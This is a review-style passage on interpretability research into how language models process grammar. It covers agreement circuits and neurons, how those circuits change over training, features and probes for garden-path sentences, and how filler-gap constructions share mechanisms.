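If a model represents grammatical number as a separate variable, that variable should not depend on particular English words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tested this in Google's Gemma 2B by patching activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, in English and in Spanish. In both languages, information about the subject's number reached the last position mainly at layer 13, where attention head 7 had the largest effect.

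This head's outputs vary most along a single direction, which separates singular from plural subjects. Several MLP neurons then respond to these outputs. The most important one in English is neuron 2069 of layer 13, which promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. (Gemma's gated MLPs allow strongly negative activations as well as positive ones.)

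Ferrando and Costa-jussà steered the model by taking the direction from English sentences and adding it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural Spanish verbs. When they subtracted the direction on sentences with plural subjects, the model switched to singular verbs. Its other top predictions stayed mostly the same. Separate associations between English nouns and English verbs could not produce this result. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with the same role, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the Spanish verb preference only for plural subjects.

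In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison from two European languages and one model family to 29 languages and five model families. They patched each attention head in turn to measure its importance in each language, then correlated these importance maps between languages. Languages whose verbs change with person and number had similar maps, while the maps of languages whose verbs do not, such as Chinese, were less similar to them. English marks agreement only in the third person singular, and its map was closer to those of the conjugating languages in that case. Heads that mattered in two languages also tended to distribute their attention similarly in both.

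The prompts were written as conjugation exercises ("Conjugation of the verb ... in present tense:") and ended with a pronoun, so no noun stood between the subject and the verb. The overlap may therefore have more to do with choosing a verb ending than with keeping track of the subject's number when another noun comes before the verb.

### Eleven training runs

The most detailed study of agreement so far is *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026). It followed the mechanism through training in pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with 8 heads each, and in ten versions of pythia-410m with different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. Pythia suits this purpose because its developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent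 Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports 154 checkpoints per model and 2.1 million tokens per training step.

The main test sentences have a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". Yao and colleagues used 400 minimal pairs to find the parts of the model that matter and 192 others to evaluate them. They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. They also used a finer measure, the agreement gap, which is the average difference in log-probability between the verb that fits the original sentence and the verb that fits its partner.

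At steps 256 and 512, every model favoured singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% and pythia-1b had reached 99.0%. Behaviour changed little after that, though accuracy slipped slightly, to a median of 91.7% for the smaller models and 94.8% for pythia-1b. Pythia-1b's remaining errors all involved a distracting noun whose number was opposite to the subject's.

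The machinery kept changing. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject by how much they supported the right verb, using the same gradient method as Arora's team, and then intervened on the top of the list. They estimated how many neurons it took to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency:

| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 (final) |
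|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In all eleven runs, the final set is smaller than the one at step 2,000, but the decline is not steady. Pythia-1b needed the fewest neurons at step 18,000, and seed 9 more than doubled its count afterwards. The sets shrink mostly by losing neurons they already contain. For example, all 21 neurons that pythia-1b needed at step 18,000 were among the 42 it needed at step 8,000.

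Seeds 3 and 4 did not follow this pattern. Both had sudden jumps in training loss, and their neuron counts jumped at the same time. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, then relearned it. Seed 3 kept the ability throughout, even though none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were among the 30 in its final set.

The route that carries number from subject to verb also changed during training. In pythia-1b at step 2,000, L15H7 and L15H2 (heads 7 and 2 of layer 15, counting from zero) carried nearly all of this information. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier, L13H7, had overtaken them. Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. L15H7 fell from 49.4% at step 2,000 to 3.9% at the end of training, when L13H7 scored 67.1%. (Gemma 2B's agreement head is also L13H7, by coincidence.) Many neurons changed routes too, and those at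 the subject that had acted through L15H7 came to act through L13H7.

The leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of the ten smaller models, sometimes to a head in an earlier layer and sometimes to one in a later layer. It stayed the same in the other four. No run kept the same top three heads.

The random seed also affects the route that number information takes from subject to verb in much smaller networks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, trained only on agreement sentences built from templates. In three networks trained from different seeds, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the upper layer reduced accuracy to about 50%. A fourth network got part of the information through the lower layer and failed only when attention was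 blocked in both layers.

A circuit diagram therefore describes one checkpoint of one training run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, however, found that the overall algorithm stays the same while its components change. The two findings are compatible, because that study looked at whole heads and MLP blocks. In pythia-1b, too, neurons at the subject, a late head and neurons at the verb divide the work both early and late in training, even though the particular components change.

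### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final checkpoint of pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a circuit from one attention head, L13H7, and 18 of the roughly 115,000 MLP neurons in the layers and positions they considered.

Ten of the neurons detect plurals at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. One of them, in layer 5, has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on both singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. This matches the plural-marking features in the smaller Pythia. L13H7 then carries the signal to the last position, where the remaining eight neurons act on the verb. Three of these promote the right form. One in layer 14 is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", and another in the same layer does the same for singular subjects and singular verbs. The other five promote the wrong form, and ablating them all widened the agreement gap by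 about 25%. Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe the mechanism, including the parts that work against correct agreement.

Four measurements of the gap show how much of the behaviour passes through this circuit:

| Condition | Agreement gap |
|---|---|
| Original sentence, model intact | +3.48 |
| Partner sentence, model intact | −3.48 |
| Original sentence, circuit set to its average | +0.76 |
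| Original sentence, circuit set to its values from the partner | −2.29 |

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the circuit has its average value:

(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 2.72 / 3.48 = 78%

Sufficiency is how far the swap takes the model from its answer on the original sentence to its answer on the partner:

(3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

The intact model makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Averaging out the circuit reduces that ratio to about two, and swapping in the partner's values makes the wrong verb about ten times as probable as the right one. Intervening on the head and every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions gave only slightly higher scores, 83% and 88%, so the neurons left out of the circuit add little along this route.

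Distributed alignment search found a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that carries almost all of the head's effect. This direction alone is 71% necessary and 71% sufficient, compared with 67% and 68% for the entire head. It scores higher because the other 255 dimensions slightly counteract it. In this head, grammatical number is therefore close to a single quantity that can be raised or lowered.

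### Where the circuit works and where it fails

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using one sentence pattern and then tested it on others, including 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They wrote the partner sentences for these openings by hand.

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
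| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit did about as well on 13 new subjects and on 36 new verb pairs, and it still worked on sentences with added adjectives or opening phrases such as "At the office". This is good evidence that the circuit isn't a store of separate word associations, which should fail on new words.

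Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced sufficiency to 42%. After the swap, the model still slightly preferred the original verb, with a gap of +0.56. The intact model still chose the right verb in these sentences, so it must do so partly by other means. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last position may work only directly after a noun phrase. After "often", information about the subject's number would still reach the last position, but other neurons would use it to choose the verb. They haven't yet tested this.

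They acknowledge that the circuit is small partly because of choices they made by hand. They added some neurons that a separate search had suggested, which made 21 candidates, and then removed the three that mattered least. They limited the circuit to one head, although L15H2 carries a weaker signal. They also left out the preposition, "near", although L13H7 draws on it about half as much as on the subject. Some information about number seems to pass through "near" on its way to the verb, much like the two-hop route in the smaller Pythia.

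The circuit also omits the first MLP layer at the subject. Ablating that layer made the right verb less than half as probable, apparently because so much else depends on it. Yao and colleagues think the model may first construct the number signal there. If so, the circuit covers how the model carries the signal and reads it out, but leaves out most of the first step, recognising that "guards" is plural.

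The subjects in these tests are also all single nouns that have a plural form, whereas "Alice and Bob" is a plural subject with no plural noun. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) searched GPT-2 Small for attention heads that handle such pairs. The best set of 23 heads reached 53% accuracy, compared with 88% for the full model. This is weak evidence that such subjects need additional mechanisms, because the search added heads one at a time and, as Africa warns, could easily have missed useful combinations.

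### The same variable in larger models

Models larger than pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, also appear to have a compact variable for grammatical number, though the evidence covers less of the path from subject to verb. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) examined six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. It searched the hidden vector at the last token for directions that both vary a lot between prompts and strongly affect the preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". In every model, one direction in the late layers met these criteria far more strongly than the rest.

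Schiffman scored agreement as the chance that a plural prompt gets a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does, so guessing would score 0.5. Keeping only this direction left the score at 0.91 or higher in every model. Removing it cut the score to 0.25 or lower, well below guessing, so the rest of the vector favours the wrong verb. Reversing the direction cut the score to 0.10 or lower. In one example, "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

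Schiffman also reversed the direction while the models wrote longer text. GPT-2 Medium continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". Llama 3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have", an error with a verb that had not been used to find the direction.

This extends the finding of a single number direction to much larger models, but only for the last stage. A late direction at the last token, chosen for its effect on verbs, could represent "a plural verb comes next" rather than "the subject is plural". The two nearly always coincide, and the experiments do not separate them. The method also does not identify the neurons and heads that produce the direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues listed individual neurons, including one in layer 29 that fires before forms of "be" in several languages, but their circuit for a sentence with a prepositional phrase had 500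 nodes. Nobody has yet found an agreement circuit in a model of that size that is nearly as small as 18 neurons and a head.

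## How models handle sentences with two possible readings

In the agreement tests, the words before the verb show which noun is the subject, but many sentence openings are ambiguous. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill may be what the politician signed, or it may be the subject of a main clause still to come, as in "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printers".

A parse is an analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure, including which noun is the subject or object of which verb. People parse incrementally, meaning that they work out the structure word by word instead of waiting for the end. In a garden-path sentence, the opening suggests one parse and a later word rules it out. Two types matter most here:

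- NP/Z: "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printers." The first verb can take a noun phrase (NP) as its object or no object at all (Z, for zero). Most readers first take "the bill" as the object of "signed", and "was" shows that it is the subject of the main clause.
- NP/S: "The guitarist knew the song was too long." Here "knew" can take either a noun phrase or a whole sentence (S). "The song" first looks like the object of "knew" and turns out to be the subject of "was".

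Psycholinguists disagree about whether people reading an ambiguous sentence hold one parse at a time (serial parsing) or several, each with a weight (parallel parsing). They also disagree about whether people modify the structure they have already built (repair) or parse the words again from the start (reanalysis) when a later word rules out the parse they favored.

These accounts must be adapted before they apply to a transformer. A language model computes its vectors at "bill" before it receives "was", and attention only reaches backwards, so those vectors never change and any correction has to happen at later positions. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) therefore define repair as later positions using the earlier features that favour one reading, such as a subject detector. They define reanalysis as later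 positions using only neutral information, such as which words occurred.

### Circuits for two readings

Hanna and Mueller studied the 70-million-parameter Pythia and Gemma 2 2B. They adapted 72 sentences from earlier work, 24 each of NP/Z, NP/S and a third type, MV/RR. In MV/RR sentences, a verb such as "brought" can be the main verb or mean "who was brought". For each ambiguous opening, they made two unambiguous ones by changing the verb. For example, "After the politician rejected the bill" allows only the garden-path reading, because "rejected" needs an object, while "After the politician arrived the bill" allows only the other reading.

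They measured a model's preference with two possible next tokens:

m = p(GP) − p(non-GP)

For NP/Z, p(GP) is the probability of a comma, which would end the clause after "the bill" and make "the bill" its object. For NP/S, p(GP) is the probability of a full stop. In both cases, p(non-GP) is the probability of "was". With ambiguous openings, both models favoured the garden-path token for NP/Z and "was" for NP/S. This fits evidence that people have less trouble with NP/S sentences. Hanna and Mueller left MV/RR out of their main analyses because Pythia gave both tokens little probability in those sentences.

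To find the circuits, they used the sparse feature circuit method of Marks and colleagues, but set each feature to zero instead of replacing it with its value from a partner prompt. They labelled the features by hand, using texts that strongly activate them. Pythia had 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S.

Most of these features are word detectors in the embeddings and the first layers. One affects the model's preference even though it is active only on "the", which fits either reading equally well. Later layers contain features that separate the readings. One in layer 4 is active wherever a subordinate clause could end, given only the words so far, and at "bill" it favours the garden-path reading. Another in the same layer responds to objects and to nouns in prepositional phrases. A feature in layer 3 responds to subjects of embedded sentences, which is what "the song" becomes if "was"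 follows. Hanna and Mueller set aside features with no clear meaning, which were active seemingly at random or on almost any text.

None of the circuits comes close to a faithfulness of 1:

| Model | Sentence type | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

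The circuit that scored 3.48 probably lacks many features that counteract the ones it contains. Reaching a score close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. A mechanism's absence from an incomplete circuit is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the mechanism could be among the features left out.

### Reversing the preferred reading

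Labels based on example texts can be wrong, so Hanna and Mueller tested them by clamping, which means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. For NP/Z sentences in Pythia they tried to produce the reading that the model disfavours:

1. At the final noun, "bill", they set the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to 0.
2. They set the end-of-clause detectors to 2.0 at the verb, "signed", and to 0 at "bill", as if the clause had ended before "the bill".
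3. They let the model finish its forward pass and compared the probabilities of the comma and "was".

"Was" now became Pythia's more likely continuation. For NP/S sentences, Hanna and Mueller did the opposite, turning subject detectors off and object detectors on at "song" and switching off features that mark verbs introducing a sentence. The full stop then became more likely. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen features barely changed either result. The reversals also occurred in a larger set of about 7,950 sentences of each type, although Hanna and Mueller had found the features using only 24 of each.

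This is good evidence that the labelled features can control Pythia's choice between the two tokens. But the random control is fairly easy to pass, because most of the 32,768 features in each autoencoder will have nothing to do with the sentence. A stricter control would clamp features that are just as active on the same words but have no grammatical label. The experimenters also chose the clamped values, so the result does not show how much the features contribute when they are not clamped.

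In Gemma, whose features take larger values, Hanna and Mueller clamped the features to 100, which reversed the NP/Z preference. For NP/S, the probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, and the probability of "was" fell to about one in a billion. The full stop was now more likely than "was", but more than 99% of the probability was on other tokens. The intervention removed the original reading, but it is unclear what replaced it.

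That case shows a weakness of the measure, which uses one token to represent a whole reading. "Is", "does" or "could" would fit the second reading as well as "was". Hanna and Mueller got the same results with sets of tokens in early runs, which makes the problem less serious for Pythia. Adding up every continuation that fits a reading is not feasible.

### Evidence that both readings are present

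Hanna and Mueller next asked whether an ambiguous opening activates features for one reading or for both. In layers 3 to 5 of Pythia, the features favouring each reading had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and on average more than half of each group was active. If each opening had activated only one group, the two average shares would add up to at most 100%. They add up to more, so at least some openings must have activated features for both readings, as parallel parsing requires.

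Finding active features for both readings does not show that the model recognises the ambiguity. To predict the next word, the model needs to give some probability to both a comma and "was". Two sets of features can do this without any component representing that the two parses exclude each other. Hanna and Mueller make this distinction and leave open whether the model recognises the ambiguity.

Which features count as active may also depend partly on how researchers split up the activations. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared 50 garden-path sentences with 50 unambiguous controls. The similarity between the sparse autoencoder codes of different words changed sharply with the type of sentence. A different decomposition separates what earlier tokens predict from what is new at the current token, and its predictive part hardly changed.

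#### Two kinds of parse probe

Probes offer another way to look for parses. The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning (2019) tests whether distances between a model's word vectors match distances in the parse. It learns a matrix B and computes, for the vectors h of words *i* and *j*,

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training brings this value close to the number of grammatical links between the two words. Joining all the words with the shortest possible set of connections then recovers a tree. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) applied the probe to GPT-2 in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* and found that it worked about as well as on BERT, an older model that reads a sentence in both directions.

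They also used it to explain how a tree can change although the earlier vectors stay fixed. In "Even though the band left the party went on", the probe first links "party" to "left". The vector at "went" is then closer to "party" than "left" is, so the shortest set of connections no longer links "left" to "party".

The structural probe always returns one complete tree without a probability, so it can't show whether a model holds two unfinished parses. Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the next step of a parser. For a pair of words, the parser can link them in one direction, link them in the other, or leave them unlinked and move on. Their most successful probe passes the two vectors through a small neural network (MLP) and gives each action *a* the probability

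P(a) ∝ exp(eₐ · MLP(h₁, h₂) + bₐ)

where eₐ and bₐ are learned. They then shifted GPT-2's vectors in the direction that made the probe favour a different parse. Continuations that fitted that parse became more probable, by about eightfold at the most responsive layer of GPT-2 Small. This goes beyond reading out information, because the shift changed the model's predictions. But two other probe designs did not produce the expected changes, and Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms.

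Hanna and Mueller trained this kind of probe on Pythia. It favoured a link between the verb and the noun for NP/Z sentences and no link for NP/S sentences, and in every layer but the last it gave the less likely parse a moderate probability. This appears to support the feature result, but the probe also gave some probability to the wrong parse in most of the unambiguous sentences, where the verb rules that parse out. Part of the apparent second reading may therefore be imprecision in the probe. The probe is also not independent evidence, because in layers 3 and 4 it relied on 35% to 45% of the features in the circuits, compared with almost none expected by chance.

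### What remains after the ambiguity is resolved

People often keep the first reading of a garden-path sentence even after they finish it. Many who read "The boy fed the chicken smiled" answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to the boy. Hanna and Mueller asked both models such questions. Pythia was right only half the time because it often gave the same answer regardless of the question. Gemma correctly answered 83.3% of the questions about NP/S sentences and 70.9% of those about NP/Z sentences.

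Hanna and Mueller then searched Gemma for features that affect p(Yes) − p(No) and compared them with the features that had predicted the next word. The two sets shared 0% of their combined features for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. The strongest features in the question circuits had little to do with grammar. Some responded to phrases such as "Certainly" and promoted "Yes". They concluded that Gemma does not repair its earlier parse, and that it does not reanalyse the sentence the way people are thought to, because it builds no new grammatical features.

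The near-zero overlap does not support such a broad conclusion. The comparison uses two short lists, and the first comes from circuits with faithfulness scores of 0.23 and 0.07. The measure may also miss the relevant features. A feature that helps Gemma reach the correct answer should make "Yes" more likely for some questions and less likely for others. If the search averaged over both kinds of question, those effects would cancel out, leaving mainly features with a constant bias towards "Yes" or "No".

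An ablation test avoids this problem because it measures accuracy. Removing the ten strongest features for either reading of NP/Z or NP/S changed accuracy by at most about four points. But removing the ten MV/RR features that most favoured the correct reading lowered accuracy on NP/Z questions from 70.9% to 60.4%. The test has only two questions for each of 24 sentences, so the drop is five answers, but it still suggests that some grammatical features affect the answers.

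#### The abandoned reading in larger models

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) is the best test so far of what happens to an abandoned parse. It covers 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Its main experiments measured whether the abandoned reading affects the text that follows, as it does in people. In a 2006 experiment that Ding cites, people completing fragments such as "While the nurse washed" gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% of the time after a version with a disambiguating comma.

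Each test starts with a sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by a new clause. The measure is

L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

A higher L means a stronger tendency to make the baby the object of "washed". Comparing the garden-path sentence only with its comma version would be misleading, because a model might simply learn that this writer omits commas. Ding therefore crossed the comma with the verb, using "slept", which cannot take an object:

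A = (L[hunted, no comma] − L[slept, no comma]) − (L[hunted, comma] − L[slept, comma])

Only the combination of "hunted" and no comma leads the model to build the object reading and then abandon it, so A estimates the effect of that reading. A was positive in all 22 models of the main experiment and averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. This is 76% as large as the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. On 48 new sets of sentences, A was again positive in all 22 models but smaller, with a median of 0.36.

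Ding then used activation patching to find where this effect comes from. At every layer, Ding replaced the vectors at "the deer" with those from the comma version, where "the deer" is already a subject. Across nine models this left 37% of the effect, and in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters it left almost nothing. Patching "ran into the woods" instead left the effect intact. When processing later text, the model therefore picks up the old reading from the vectors at "the deer", which it computed before it reached "ran".

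The vectors after "ran" have a different effect. After one garden-path sentence, models predict the correct structure more strongly in the next one, especially when the disambiguating word was more surprising. This adaptation mainly affects how well a model predicts the next garden-path sentence, while the old reading mainly affects the text the model produces. When the models wrote their own continuations, up to 29% of those following a garden-path sentence were also garden-path sentences without a comma.

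Ding's results confirm that traces of both readings coexist in a model's activations, and extend this finding to much larger models. The two traces can sit at different positions, one before the disambiguating word and one after it. The results also revise the claim that models do not reuse their earlier parse. Models do reuse it in the text that follows, though they may not when answering questions. Ding also asked the models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" In the ten models that answered control questions correctly, the tendency to say "yes" was weakly correlated or uncorrelated with the size of A (−0.30 to 0.15). Question answering therefore seems a poor way to find out what happened to a parse.

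A noun's role as object is also harder to isolate than grammatical number, which a single direction largely captures. Ding trained a probe that distinguished objects from subjects with 96% to 99% accuracy in seven models. Moving the noun's vectors along the probe's direction weakened the old reading more than moving them along random directions, but only in three of the seven models.

#### Questions, plausibility and written reasoning

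Comprehension questions show how often larger models misinterpret these sentences. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested 31 models and found that garden-path sentences were unusually hard for the strong ones. When set to reason briefly, GPT-5 scored 93.7% on other difficult sentences but 46.8% on garden paths. At its highest reasoning setting, its scores on the four types of garden path were 29 to 55 points higher. Most smaller reasoning models did not improve consistently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, wrote somewhat longer reasoning for garden-path sentences than for matched controls. Written reasoning lets a model process the sentence again in later forward passes, which none of the circuit studies covers.

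People scored only 25.8% on the garden-path questions, but a wrong answer does not always mean a wrong parse. If a deer ran into the woods while a man hunted, he may well have been hunting that deer. Answering "yes" when asked whether he hunted the deer still counts as an error, because the sentence does not state that he did. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), changing "deer" to "child", an implausible thing to hunt, improved people's accuracy more than reordering the clauses to remove the garden path. Many models showed the same pattern.

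### Comparison with human reading times

Psychologists usually measure the difficulty of a garden path by how much longer people take to read the disambiguating word and the words just after it. The standard way to derive a prediction from a language model is surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

According to surprisal theory, reading time rises in proportion to a word's surprisal. Surprisal estimates from language models correctly predict that ambiguity slows readers but greatly underestimate the delay. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives an example for main verb/reduced relative (MV/RR) sentences. The ambiguity raises GPT-2's surprisal by about 4 bits, and in ordinary sentences each bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds. The delay in human readers is more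 than 300 milliseconds.

One possible reason is that language models keep more parses open than people can. Timkey and colleagues tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, models that predict words from explicit parses. These allowed them to limit the number of parses, *k*, directly:

P(next word) = Σₛ P(next word | parse s) · P(parse s), summed over the *k* most probable parses

The predicted delays were largest when *k* was small, roughly 2 to 10, but still far below the human ones. Even when the researchers removed every parse compatible with the correct reading, the model assigned the disambiguating word far too high a probability to predict delays as long as the human ones. A difference in the number of open parses therefore can't explain the gap, and Timkey and colleagues suggest that people need an additional process such as reanalysis.

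Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, weaken the argument for that extra process. The original GPT-2 Small predicted between 7% and 19% of the human delay, depending on the type of sentence. After they trained it further to make its surprisal match human reading times, it predicted between 73% and 83% on held-out sentences, and its predictions of reading times for ordinary text also improved. A language model can therefore produce delays of nearly human size through surprisal alone, so the failure of unmodified models does not prove that people reanalyse. But Yoshida and colleagues did not examine the model's internals, and a model trained to match the delays is weak evidence about how models trained only on text resolve an ambiguity.

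Another approach is to measure how much the parse changes instead of how improbable the word is. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, compare the probabilities of all possible parses before a word (q) with those after it (p):

D(p, q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ p(parse) · (p(parse)/q(parse))^(α − 1)

The result is zero if the word changes nothing, and a higher α puts more weight on the most probable parses. This measure correctly ranked NP/S as the easiest type for people, NP/Z as harder and MV/RR as the hardest, while ordinary surprisal predicted that MV/RR and NP/S would be equally hard. The new measure still underestimated the delays and did not explain why some sentences of the same type are harder than others. Zhou and colleagues took the probabilities from a parser they trained for the purpose, so their result supports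 an account of human reading but doesn't show whether language models make a similar update internally.

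## Whether different sentence constructions share a mechanism

A model could have a separate mechanism for every sentence pattern or one that serves several. Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit worked in several patterns, but in all of them a subject determined the form of its verb. A harder test uses constructions that look different but that linguists analyse in the same way. In such a test, a mechanism is abstract to the extent that an intervention learned on one construction has the predicted effect on another.

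### Fillers and gaps

In "I wonder what the lion ate", the word "what" stands for the thing eaten, but it comes before the verb, and no object follows "ate". Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position after "ate" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" is a cleft, a construction that emphasises one phrase. It also has a filler ("the gazelle") and a gap after "ate", and many theories of grammar treat both sentences as cases of the same dependency.

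Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models also process them alike. They used seven constructions and paired each sentence with a partner that has no filler, so that an object has to follow the verb:

| Construction | With a filler | Continuation | Without a filler | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
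| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | . | I wonder if the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
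| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | . | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

### Transfer to a new construction

Boguraev and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At every layer, and at every position from the filler to the verb, they learned a single direction. Replacing the value along it in "I know that the man liked" with the value from "I know who the man liked" should make the model expect a full stop instead of "him". Their score adds the preference for "him" before the swap to the preference for the full stop after it:

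odds = log(P(him) / P(.)), before the swap + log(P(.) / P(him)), after the swap

A swap that has no effect scores zero. If, before the swap, "him" is ten times as probable as the full stop, and after it a tenth as probable, the score is 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6. The score was averaged over the test sentences, and the best layer at each position was kept.

In the main experiment, they learned each direction on all the constructions but one and then tested it on the one left out. They also varied animacy, meaning whether the filler refers to a living thing, which decides between "who" and "what". The coefficients of their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model imply these average scores:

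| Test sentences | Odds at the filler | Odds at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction used in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction used in training, other animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Testing on a construction not used in training lowers the score by less than one point at the verb but halves it at the filler. At the verb, having trained on the construction has no significant effect in the regression. Animacy affects the results at both positions, although it has no role in theories of filler-gap dependencies. The two larger models gave similar results.

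Two control tasks scored significantly lower than all four conditions at every position. One was subject-verb agreement, and the other used pairs such as "Last night some man ran", which a full stop can follow, and "Yesterday that boy liked", which needs an object such as "him". These pairs have the same continuations as many of the filler-gap pairs but no filler, so a direction that only replaced pronouns with full stops should have worked on them too.

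### Common and rare constructions

When Boguraev and colleagues learned directions on one construction at a time, the directions transferred unevenly to the others. They suspected frequency was a factor. In 16,622 sentences from the web, they counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 direct questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalisations. Directions learned on other constructions tended to work better on rare constructions than on common ones. Directions learned on common constructions also transferred somewhat better, though this trend was weak.

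Boguraev and colleagues concluded that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. Two constructions did not fit this trend: relative clauses, which were the most common but transferred poorly to others, and topicalisation, which was rare but benefited little from transfer. The researchers point out that both differ from the other constructions in features, such as the type of filler, that their regressions link to weaker transfer. The frequency account is still a hypothesis, because they tested few constructions and explained the exceptions only after seeing the results.

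Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested it on a model trained on roughly the amount of language a child encounters by the age of 12. The model has the architecture of GPT-2 Small and learned from about 100 million words, including child-directed speech, subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. They compared direct questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from it. After 100 million tokens of training, the odds scores were:

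| Direction learned on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalisation | 7.8 | 9.8 |

Directions transferred both ways between questions and topicalisation, so a model can develop a partly shared mechanism from this much text. Transfer was stronger from topicalisation to questions, the opposite of what the frequency account predicts. Desai and Nair contradict themselves about later training, writing in the text that this difference disappears but in a figure caption that it persists and slightly increases.

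The mechanism also developed slowly. Scores were around 3 after 10 million tokens, which corresponds to the input of a child between two and five, and passed 8 only after about 50 million. Children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that learning from next-word prediction alone needs far more data than children receive, and that children must have some language-specific bias. The delay is clear for this model, but the evidence for an innate bias is weaker, because they tested one small network trained only on text, and an odds score under intervention is not comparable to an infant's behaviour in an experiment.

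### Shared attention heads

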